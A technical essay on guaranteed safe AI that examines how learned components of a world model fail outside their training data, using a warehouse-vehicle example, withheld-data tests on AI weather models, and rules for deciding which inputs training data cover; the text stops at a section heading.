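# Limiting safety guarantees to what a world model's learned parts were trained on

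## What a safety guarantee assumes about the learned parts of its world model

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches in which developers give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee can be a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm, and a computer derives it from a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the family and set out its general form in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They wanted AI in critical roles to meet standards like those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and argued that testing alone cannot show that a system meets them, because testers can find failures but cannot show that none remain.

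The scheme has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions change its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* uses the world model to check the system against the specification, and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit. In the formal version, a policy π chooses actions based on past observations. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of π and m, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the number falls in a permitted range.

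That definition does not refer to the real world. Everything the verifier uses comes from m, so where m is wrong, the proof is still mathematically valid but guarantees nothing about what will happen.

### The gap between the model and the world

Critics of the framework have pressed this point. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool, PropCheck, to guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. The guarantee did not cover the physics of landing, or even a short circuit in the computer running the software. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so no such proof could address the other 80% or so. Zac Hatfield-Dodds,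 in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the three-part scheme only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, concedes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the guarantees are about a model, but answers that the model can be vague as long as it is true. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees is useless for predicting the exact temperature, but a proof can rely on it if the temperature does stay below 50. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything the world can do and probably a good deal more. This is also why m returns a set of distributions in the formal definition. The modeller can leave some things open, and the verifier must check every possibility in the set.

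That is a good answer when somebody can establish the limits, but it is much weaker when part of the model is a *learned component*, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from fitting data. In Ammann's own example, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation fitted to data, and represented the contact between ball and soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot beat most humans, but there was no certified bound on the springs' error. Ammann would rely on a monitor to detect when real data drift away from the simulation.

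Engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers and some self-driving functions, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect hand-written models to give the best understanding of where they apply. But they doubt that this method will extend to economies, ecosystems or human users, where some of the model has to be learned from data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that a physics simulator may come with explicit conditions of validity, whereas a learned model depends on assumptions about its data and how well it generalises. Those assumptions are easy to lose, since uncertainty bounds and operational assumptions often stay outside the model altogether, as Zou (2026) observes in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes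 building them in, using learned models that a verifier can analyse, and cites early work in which the error of the learned abstraction is measurable.

### A vehicle, a wet floor and a barrier

In an invented example, an automatic vehicle in a warehouse has to brake before it reaches a barrier. Its world model contains a neural network that takes the vehicle's speed and the wetness of the floor, and returns a probability distribution for the stopping distance. Wetness runs from 0 for a dry floor to 1 for standing water.

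| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Training stops | 100,000 |
| Held-out stops, kept back for testing | 300,000 |
| Speeds in the data | 0.5 to 3.0 m/s |
| Wetness in the data | 0 to 0.4 |
| Missing from all the data | speed above 2.5 m/s together with wetness above 0.3 |
| Specification | at most a 1% chance of hitting the barrier in a shift of 100 stops |

One way to write such a world model is as a *probabilistic program*. *Embedded-model flows* (2021) describes probabilistic programming as specifying a joint probability distribution through a program that includes random sampling steps. For the vehicle, four lines are enough:

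```
wetness  ~ wetness_net(hour)              # neural prior
reading  ~ sensor(wetness)                # written by hand
distance ~ stopping_net(speed, wetness)   # neural likelihood
hit      = distance > gap                 # arithmetic
```

The sign `~` means "draw at random from". Running the program many times shows how often the vehicle hits the barrier. An inference algorithm can also work backwards from a sensor reading to estimate the probable wetness of the floor. Languages such as Pyro and Edward let programmers mix neural networks with ordinary code. This is part of the reason Dalrymple and colleagues favour probabilistic programs as world models.

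The two networks do different jobs. A *neural prior* gives the probability of something unobserved before any observation comes in, here how wet the floor is likely to be at a given hour. A *neural likelihood* gives the probability of an observation or next state, given the model's other variables, here the stopping distance. *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) writes the whole distribution as

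p(x, y) = p(y | x) · ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎)

where x stands for the unobserved quantities and y for the data. The product on the right is the prior, built up one random choice at a time, and p(y | x) is the likelihood. A network can supply any of these factors.

Nothing in the code marks the third line as less reliable than the fourth. `stopping_net` returns a distribution in the same format for a speed of 1.0 and a wetness of 0.1, where its training data included many similar stops, as for a speed of 2.8 and a wetness of 0.35, where it included none. A verifier without further information will treat the two distributions alike.

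### Support and extrapolation

The *training support* is the region of inputs where the training distribution puts probability. *Extrapolation* is prediction outside that region; *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) writes the condition as p(x) = 0. For the vehicle, a stop at 1.0 m/s on a floor of wetness 0.1 is inside the support. A stop at 2.8 m/s on a floor of wetness 0.35 is extrapolation, even though the data contain many stops at that speed and many at that wetness. Some authors use "extrapolation" only for points outside the convex hull of the data, which is the smallest convex shape that contains all the data points. In practice, we have only a finite sample from the training distribution, so we have to estimate the edge of the support, and there are several competing ways to do this.

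Neural networks extrapolate badly because they make almost no assumptions about the process behind the data. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) identifies this as their strength where data are dense and the cause of arbitrary behaviour where data are missing. One common type, the ReLU network, builds its output from flat pieces joined at creases, and training places the creases where there are data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that nothing prompts another crease past the last data point, so the outermost piece continues indefinitely. Suppose such a network learns f(x) = x² from points between −3 and 3, and its last piece has the slope of the curve at 3. At x = 10 it will return 51 instead of 100, with no error message.

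Gaps between data points can cause just as much trouble, and the vehicle's missing corner is partly such a gap. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* reports on 100 small networks that differed only in their random seed and were trained on inputs at just two values, 0 and 1. All of them predicted well at those values, but each behaved differently in between. A developer who trains one network sees only one of these behaviors and has no sign that a different seed would have produced another.

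The failure is more dangerous because wrong answers often come with narrow error bars. In *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling*, Nzoyem (2026) describes the typical predictions outside the training range as unrealistic but overconfident. A model could, for example, wrongly predict a narrow range of stopping distances, all well short of the barrier.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

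*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the process itself. Two stops at the same speed and wetness end at slightly different distances, and recording more stops will not remove that variation. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a gambler choosing among roulette wheels without knowing the odds on any of them. The gambler could learn the odds by watching the wheels for long enough, but the next spin would still be random.

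*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty often depends on the chosen class of models, since a richer model may capture structure that a simpler one treats as noise. If tyre wear explains some of the scatter in stopping distances, that part of the scatter appears aleatoric when a network's only inputs are speed and wetness, but not once wear is added as an input.

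The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the kind that more data can reduce, creates a more serious problem for anyone writing a guarantee because it doesn't specify where the data must come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which the training data carry no information about a hidden quantity J. The uncertainty about J stays at log 2, the same as for a fair coin toss, however many examples come from the same source. A single observation taken elsewhere, at X = 1, removes it completely. The paper therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more samples can reduce from epistemic uncertainty that only data from a new source can reduce.

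The gap in the vehicle's training data is of the latter kind. Another 100,000 stops from the same operation would make the network more accurate everywhere except in that gap, where improvement is most needed. An afternoon of deliberate tests at 2.8 m/s on a wet floor would help more.

### The simple bound, and where its ε comes from

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a very simple calculation to show how a guarantee can take model error into account. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a verifier has proved, within the model, that a property holds for n steps. Then the property should hold in the real world with probability at least

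(1 − ε)ⁿ

The proof applies if the model is right at every step. If the model has at least a 1 − ε chance of being right at each step, given that it was right at all earlier steps, then multiplying these chances over n steps gives a lower bound of (1 − ε)^n on the chance that the proof applies. If ε limits only the average error rate at each step, the lower bound is 1 − nε, which is nearly the same when nε is small.

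If each stop counts as one step, a shift has n = 100. The bound is then 99.0% when ε is 1 in 10,000, 90.5% when it is 1 in 1,000, and 36.6% when it is 1 in 100. The vehicle's 1% allowance therefore requires an ε of about 1 in 10,000, even if a proof rules out all collisions within the model. A full bound must also count any collisions the model predicts.

The developer could try to get ε from the held-out stops. Suppose the network made no errors on any of the 300,000, under some agreed definition of an error. The standard 95% upper limit on its error rate would then be about 3 in 300,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is a tenth of what the specification allows. But that limit applies only to stops like those 300,000. None of them came from the fast, wet corner, so the limit would be the same even if the network were wrong there every time.

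Even one stop in the corner can greatly weaken the guarantee. Suppose 99 stops in a shift each have an ε of 1 in 10,000, and one more stop falls in the corner, where the model is wrong with probability 0.3. The bound drops from 99% to about 69%. The vehicle might still stop in time, since a wrong model does not always lead to a collision, but the developer can no longer promise that it will. The 0.3 is also made up. Without data from the corner, the only upper bound the developer can justify for that probability is 1.

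Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the general problem. They warn that many machine-learning methods tend to be confidently wrong in novel situations, and that the assumptions in a world model may hold only part of the time. They therefore ask modellers to represent and account for the domain of applicability and the epistemic uncertainty of the different pieces of the model, and they want the relevant parts to be open to audit or monitoring at run time. For models derived from physics, they also make it part of the specification that the system never leaves the domain where the theory is known to be accurate. In their self-driving car example, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If the assumptions fail, a backup system keeps to a smaller core specification, because switching off the controller of a moving car is not safe.

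A *conditional guarantee* bounds the probability of harm only while the system stays in a *known region*, the set of inputs for which somebody has bounded the learned component's error. It therefore needs a run-time monitor to check that the system is still in that region. One commenter on Ammann's essay thought run-time monitoring an excellent idea that "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This objection applies only to an unconditional guarantee. The remaining practical questions are whether the monitor is reliable and whether the region is large enough for the system to do useful work in it.

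The tools for this may not exist yet. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a research programme of the British funding agency ARIA, keeps run-time monitoring as an extra layer of defence, but starts with cybersecurity and leaves richer physical systems until the tools mature.

Anyone who issues or judges a conditional guarantee must first find out how the learned component fails beyond its training data. They then define the region the data cover, measure the network's uncertainty, and build and calibrate a flag that signals when the vehicle leaves that region. They can write a bound that holds inside the region only after these steps, and they must keep monitoring the boundary for as long as the vehicle runs.

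## Finding out how a learned model fails beyond its data: tests on weather forecasting

A developer cannot measure a network's error where there are no data, but can remove a region that does have data from the training set, train a new network from scratch, and compare its predictions with the removed examples. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes an early case. In 2019, Scher and Messori trained a network to imitate the Lorenz-63 system, a small set of equations with chaotic solutions. The network reproduced the system's motion almost perfectly when its training data covered all of it, but did very poorly on any part removed from the training data.

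Weather forecasting offers the same test at full scale. An AI weather model is a learned world model without actions. A neural network takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state some hours later, and forecasters feed the output back in to make longer forecasts. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physical model. Forecasters also still run models that solve the equations of atmospheric motion. Those equations are not limited to conditions in the historical record, so the learned models can be compared with a method that does not depend on the same training data.

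### Removing the strong storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, withheld training data from FourCastNet, a network that predicts 20 atmospheric variables six hours ahead, to test whether it could learn about the strongest tropical cyclones from weaker ones. Pressure at the centre of a cyclone falls as the storm strengthens, so they deleted every sample from the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This roughly means every cyclone of Category 3 to 5. They also deleted the two samples before each of these, because part of the training used the weather two steps ahead as a target, which could have been a strong storm. In total they removed a quarter of the data.

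Losing that much data might harm a network whatever the data contained, so the team built a control set of the same size and seasonal mix by deleting samples at random but keeping every strong storm. Two other sets each lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin. For each set, the team trained five networks from different random starts, 25 in all, and each network took about a week to train on four A100 graphics processors. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, counting a storm as Category 5 if its pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

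| Training set | What it lacked | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Control | A random quarter of samples, none with strong storms | About as good as with the full set |
| No strong tropical storms | All samples below 988 hPa in the tropics | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| No strong Western Pacific storms | Samples below 988 hPa in that basin | Many Pacific storms well below 970 hPa |
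| No strong North Atlantic storms | Samples below 988 hPa in that basin | Much better for Atlantic storms than with none at all |

Hurricane Lee, in 2023, shows the failure most clearly. Its winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours. For each training set, the team made 255 forecasts of Lee by starting each of the five networks from 51 slightly different estimates of the initial weather. When the networks were trained on the full set or the control set, almost all 255 forecasts passed the Category 5 threshold, about a day late. When the strong storms were removed from training, every forecast had the hurricane weaken at first and then slowly recover, with the pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on those forecasts would have warned of a moderate Category 3 storm.

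Nothing in those forecasts revealed the error. All five networks made it, which can easily happen when their data has the same gap. The 51 starting points did little to expose it, since the team had shrunk the differences between them to a tenth of their original size. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that tiny differences in the starting weather spread much more slowly in AI weather models than in physics-based ones. Close agreement among AI forecasts from nearly identical starts is therefore weak evidence that the outcome is certain.

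Forecasts for the other 19 storms showed much the same pattern. When the forecasts started a day before a storm crossed 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong storms had some skill at first, but the predicted strengthening slowed sharply near that pressure. When the forecasts started a day after the crossing, these networks predicted that the storm would weaken back towards intensities found in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to blow up.

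The usual scores did not reveal any of this. The networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others over the globe and over the tropics as a whole. They also matched the others on Category 1 and 2 storms. They even matched them on the tracks of the Category 5 storms, because large-scale winds steer a cyclone and those winds were not unusual.

A check on physical consistency would not have helped either. Above the lowest layer of air, the pressure gradient in a cyclone roughly balances the Coriolis and centrifugal forces. Within about 200 km of the storm's centre, the forecasts broke this balance whether or not the training data included strong storms, so an alarm based on it would have gone off for both the good networks and the bad ones.

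### Which experience carries over

The networks trained without strong storms from only one basin did much better in that basin than those trained without any strong storms. They predicted strengthening for every storm tested, and in the Western Pacific they came close to the full version on 3 of 13 storms. Sun and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because the inputs implicitly reveal location and a network could have tied strong storms to one ocean. They explain the result by saying that cyclones work in essentially the same way in both basins.

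The 988 hPa limit applied only to the tropics, so the reduced training set still included many mid-latitude storms with pressures as low as those of a Category 5 cyclone. These storms did not help the model. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from convection and condensing water vapour, whereas mid-latitude storms grow from temperature contrasts. Winds in tropical cyclones also rise markedly as the pressure falls, while mid-latitude storms often have modest winds even at very low pressure.

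A monitor that checked only whether the pressure lay within the global range of the training data would have classed these cyclones as familiar, even though their combination of pressure, wind and the rest of the atmospheric state was unfamiliar. The warehouse vehicle's missing corner is the same problem on a smaller scale.

A model can also do well on a withheld-data test. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports such a result for StormGen, a model that generates rainfall fields. Its developers withheld from training all 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave StormGen the initial rainfall of each withheld storm and a setting for extreme storms, and many of the generated storms were well within that extreme range. Generating such a storm on request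 is easier than forecasting that one is coming, but the result is still a good reason to test each model instead of assuming the outcome.

### Weather that broke the record

Retraining the largest weather models is too expensive for most testers. A cheaper method is to collect events from after the training period that were more extreme than any in it. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) did this for all land outside Antarctica in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They took the highest and lowest values for each grid cell and calendar month in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, then looked for later values beyond them. For 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce many.

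Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models were mostly more accurate over all weather in 2020. For record-breaking events, however, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times, and its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record, as if each model had a soft cap near the most extreme value in its training data. The AI models also tended to make errors on the same events, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to biases from shared training data.

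Critics have since found two weaknesses in that comparison. The AI models issue a single forecast, which their training pushes towards the average of possible outcomes. HRES is one physical simulation, which may overshoot or undershoot. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing the two on extremes mistakes a difference in forecast type for a difference in quality.

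Suppose the temperature on some future day follows a bell curve with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, and a forecaster knows this exactly. The best forecast of the average is 41 °C. If we keep only the days that turn out hotter than 42 °C, their average is about 42.5 °C, so the forecast looks 1.5 degrees too low. On days hotter than 43 °C, it looks 2.4 degrees too low. The error grows as the threshold rises, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) concludes that growing underprediction cannot by itself prove a failure to extrapolate. The same reasoning weakens the evidence from shared errors, because three models that all predict the average will miss many of the same extremes.

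Zhang and colleagues knew about the selection problem. When they chose cases by what the models had forecast instead of by what happened, HRES still performed better.

The second weakness is that Zhang and colleagues mostly scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison using the same reference for all the models. Two days ahead, the AI models had smaller errors on heat and cold records against ERA5, while HRES had smaller errors against the operational analysis. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference.

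Newer AI models avoid the averaging problem by producing an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts. Wessel and colleagues tested two of them, GenCast and FGN (also called WeatherNext 2), against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 11% to 21% for GenCast and 9% to 17% for FGN. The AI ensembles also scored better against 5,778 weather stations, but the results against ERA5 were mixed.

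So physics-based models are no longer generally better at forecasting record heat. The results for wind are less favourable to AI. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' tests of four AI ensembles, the AI advantage shrank or disappeared for larger records and longer lead times. Even for heat, about 99% of FGN's improvement two days ahead came from cases where no record occurred. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but someone who has to bound the probability of harm will care more about missed records. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

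These objections are much weaker against the cyclone experiment because it had a control. The networks trained with and without strong storms differed only in the contents of their training data. They had the same design and training objective, forecast the same 20 storms, and were compared with the same reference data, so averaging and selection would have affected both groups.

### Two successes

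The best-known success of an AI model beyond its local record is the forecast of the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, report 144 mm of rain at Dubai Airport, about as much as normally falls in a year and a half. In ERA5, 12-hour rainfall averaged over a 100 km by 100 km square around the city peaked at 60 mm, while the highest value for that area in the training data was 33 mm. GraphCast predicted a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi predicted the timing well, but its five-day forecast stayed below 33 mm.

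In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) think that GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai came from learning from similar events in other places, which they call *translocation*, rather than from extrapolation. They found many storms of the same type in the training data, elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, with as much rain or more. They also traced the inputs that influenced the forecast to an area stretching from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. Translocation fits what happened when FourCastNet was trained without the strong storms of one basin.

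The researchers lacked the resources to retrain GraphCast without those other storms, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. In the same paper, GraphCast did poorly on five even wetter storms of this type, each with more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the Dubai storm fairly accurately, so the case shows no particular advantage for AI.

The Dubai case changes how to read the record counts of Zhang and colleagues. A local record may be ordinary weather for another region in the training data, so a good forecast of one does not prove that a model can extrapolate. The case does not affect the result on Category 5 cyclones, because the training data for that test contained no comparable tropical storm from any region.

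The second success concerns cyclones themselves. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested GenCast, FGN and FourCastNet 3 (a successor to the network in the withheld-storm experiment) on 178 tropical cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and from 2025. For the 2025 storms with enough usable tracks, FGN predicted the storm's location better than ECMWF's ensemble in about 90% of cases. For the earlier years, GenCast did so in 68% and FourCastNet 3 in 58%. The forecasts also kept a realistic link between wind and pressure, with a rank correlation in 2025 of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in ECMWF's analysis.

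These results are strong evidence against a general claim that AI models handle cyclones badly. But FGN and GenCast still made the peak winds too weak at short and intermediate lead times, and the spread of their forecasts did not match the actual errors well. More importantly, their training data still included strong storms, so the evaluation does not show how well these newer models would forecast such storms without having trained on any. Even the FourCastNet trained without strong storms forecasts tracks well, so good tracks would not settle that question. Sun and colleagues expect their finding to apply to other models that learn in a similar way, but they tested only one, and repeating the test on a current ensemble model would be very useful.

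### Running the test on the vehicle

For the warehouse vehicle the test is much cheaper, because its network has only two inputs. The developer cannot test the missing corner, where speed exceeds 2.5 m/s and wetness exceeds 0.3, but can test the area around it:

1. **Withhold a larger corner.** Remove every training stop with speed above 2.0 m/s and wetness above 0.2. If the log divides one stop into several records, remove them all. Then train five new networks from random starting weights. Adjusting the existing network would not do, because it has already learned from the removed stops.
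2. **Train a control.** Remove the same number of stops at random from the rest of the data, keep the larger corner, and train five more networks.
3. **Score both groups on the same stops.** Use the held-out stops from the larger corner, and report this score separately from the overall one. Messori and colleagues recommend the same separation for weather extremes.
4. **Move the boundary.** Repeat the test with a larger or smaller piece removed, to see how quickly the error rises with distance from the remaining data.

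The developer chooses these stops by speed and wetness, which are known before braking starts, rather than by how long each stop turned out to be. This avoids the selection effect that complicated the weather records.

A large error in the withheld corner is worse when the predicted range is narrow, because nothing will warn the verifier. The developer should count how often the real stopping distance falls outside the network's 95% range. If that happens far more than 5% of the time in the corner, while the control stays near 5%, the network is failing without warning. Another sign would be predicted distances that level off near the longest ones left in the training data, as the cyclone pressures did near 988 hPa. Agreement among the five networks is reassuring only if they disagree more where they are wrong, which the developer should check.

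If the networks fail this test, the developer has good reason not to trust the original network in the real gap. Passing is much weaker evidence in the network's favor, and it puts no bound on the error there. Stops in the real gap are faster and on wetter roads than those used for scoring. If the wheels start to lock and slide, training on gentler stops may help as little as training on mid-latitude storms helped with forecasting tropical cyclones.

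## Deciding which inputs the training data cover

Because a network can fail on inputs outside its training data, a guarantee needs a rule for deciding which inputs the data cover. Several rules are in common use, and they disagree about the corner missing from the vehicle's data. For example, two stops in that corner are both on a floor of wetness 0.35, one at 2.8 m/s and the other at 2.6 m/s. The training data contain nothing like either.

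The table assumes that the 100,000 training stops are spread evenly over the covered speeds and wetness levels, with both variables rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Stop at 2.8 m/s | Stop at 2.6 m/s | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of each variable | Inside | Inside | |
| Convex hull | Outside | Inside | |
| Distance to the nearest training stop | 0.12 | 0.04 | About 0.0015 between neighbouring training stops |
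| Mahalanobis distance from the centre | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 for a stop at 0.5 m/s on a dry floor |
| Density, from the 10 nearest training stops | 1/500 of normal | 1/60 of normal | |

The range rule counts an input as covered if each variable falls between its smallest and largest values in the training data. Because the rule checks each variable separately, it can't detect an unfamiliar combination of familiar values. A monitor that checks only a cyclone's pressure also misses unfamiliar combinations.

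The convex hull contains every weighted average of the data points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Its edge crosses the missing corner in a straight line from 3.0 m/s at wetness 0.3 to 2.5 m/s at wetness 0.4. At 2.8 m/s that line is at wetness 0.34, so the faster stop falls just outside. The slower stop falls inside, halfway between a stop at 2.7 m/s on wetness 0.3 and one at 2.5 m/s on wetness 0.4. A weighted average need not be near any data point, and *Everything all at once* (2025), a paper on mixtures of environmental exposures such as pesticides, warns that regions inside the hull may have little or no support in the data.

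Hull membership still gives some information about how reliable a prediction is. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, tested three kinds of classifier on 109 data sets and scored test points inside and outside the hull separately, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Support vector machines averaged 0.85 inside and 0.76 outside, and random forests 0.88 and 0.82. Predictions were worse outside, but there were many errors inside too. *Identification of high-reliability regions of machine learning predictions in materials science* (2023), which used only five input features, found nearly all the large errors outside the hull in all but one data set.

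Measuring the distance to the nearest training stop reveals both of the vehicle's problem stops, but the result depends on the units. In the original units, both stops are 0.05 from the nearest data, because a floor 0.05 drier would put either stop in the covered region. After rescaling, the faster stop is three times as far away as the slower one. Neither result is correct until someone decides what change in wetness counts as much as a 1 m/s change in speed.

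The Mahalanobis distance takes its scale from the data. For an input x, it is

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

where μ is the average of the training inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how widely they vary in each direction. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, show that several standard formulas for a model's uncertainty have this form, and chemists use a close relative called leverage. Its weakness is that it describes the data by a single ellipse. The vehicle's data have a bite taken out of one corner, and the ellipse covers the bite. It even rates a slow stop on a dry floor, where there are plenty of data, as stranger than either stop in the gap.

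A density estimate can follow an irregular shape. One version finds the k training points nearest to x and computes

density = (k − 1) / (M · V)

where M is the number of training points and V is the volume of the ball around x that just reaches the k-th neighbour. In the gap the ball has to grow large before it meets any data, so the density is low. For a network with two inputs and 100,000 examples, this is probably the best of the five rules.

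### Above a hundred dimensions

If the vehicle judged the floor from a camera image instead of a wetness sensor, the network would have thousands of inputs, and the hull would fail in the opposite way, by excluding almost every new image.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that in data with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls in the convex hull of the training data. They cite a theorem about N points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As they state it, the chance that a new point lands in the hull tends to 1 as d grows if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. For d = 100, the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 10¹³ points.

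The 1988 proof behind the theorem concerns the sample size at which some point first falls inside the hull of the others. A far larger sample is needed for the hull to contain most *new* points. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) gives Pivovarov's result that, for points drawn from a ball, N must reach about d^(d/2), which is 10¹⁰⁰ when d = 100. For points drawn from a cube, the threshold is about 2.14^d, or 10³³ for the same d. These formulas are exact only in the limit of large d, but no data set comes close to either number, so the larger requirement strengthens the argument. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for several families of distribution.

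In high dimensions, most of the volume lies near the surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) explains. In a 100-dimensional ball, more than 99% of the volume lies in the outer 5% of the radius. A new point is therefore almost always close to the surface and falls outside the convex hull of a limited sample.

Balestriero and colleagues then checked real images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and from CIFAR and ImageNet (photographs). They kept only a central patch or a shrunken copy of each image and measured what share of test images fell in the hull of the training images. That share dropped exponentially as they kept more pixels, and was negligible long before they reached the full image. They also randomly picked some of the 512 internal features of ResNet-18, an image network.

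| Test images in the hull | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

They concluded that successful networks extrapolate all the time, so extrapolation in this sense tells us little about accuracy.

How likely the convex hull of the training data is to contain a new point depends on the number of dimensions of the smallest *flat* space that contains the data. Images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, but that alone doesn't put new images inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues tested an extreme case, with data on a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions, and the new points still fell outside the hull.

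Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted this geometry but thought they had measured in the wrong space. If two training points are the ends of an arc, every other point on the arc lies between them when measured along it. But those points fall outside the hull of the two training points, which is the straight line joining them.

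To represent the images with fewer numbers, he trained image classifiers with 128 units in the last hidden layer, then trained an autoencoder on the activity of those units. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the input from them. He fed the reconstructed activity back into the classifier. If accuracy didn't drop, the compressed version had kept everything the classifier needed. Four to eight numbers were enough, and in those coordinates almost all test images lay in the hull of the training images.

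With a bottleneck of 16 numbers, only about half of the test images were in the hull, which made it possible to compare images inside and outside it. Distance to the nearest training image was a much better predictor than hull membership of whether the classifier would be right. The classifier was more likely to misclassify images that were inside the hull but far from any training image, and it usually classified images correctly when they were outside the hull but close to a training image.

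The two papers disagree about whether networks interpolate, which depends on the choice of space, but they agree that being outside the hull of the raw data is weak evidence about accuracy. The agreement matters more for a guarantee. I would not rely heavily on the autoencoder's hull either, because the autoencoder learned only from training images and could map a very strange image close to where it maps ordinary ones.

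Later work also found problems with using the convex hull of the training data to decide which inputs are covered. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that classifying images requires significant extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space. In *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials* (2021), Zeni, Anelli and colleagues studied models that predict the energies and forces of atoms. When they described each atom's surroundings by two numbers, every test case was in the hull. With 10 to 20 numbers, almost none were except exact copies of training cases, but the models needed that many numbers to reach their best accuracy. Average force error rose as the density of training points fell, but the exact relation changed with the material, the model and the way of describing the atoms. Density can therefore be used to rank inputs by risk, but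 not to predict the size of the error.

*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses "extrapolation" only for points outside the convex hull of the training data but still in the flat space that the data span, and "hyperpolation" for points outside that space. The distinction is useful for machines with redundant sensors. If the vehicle had two wetness sensors that always agreed during training, their readings would lie on a single line, and any pair of readings that disagreed would lie outside it. More training data on that line would not show how the network behaves when the sensors disagree.

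### High density is not the same as familiar
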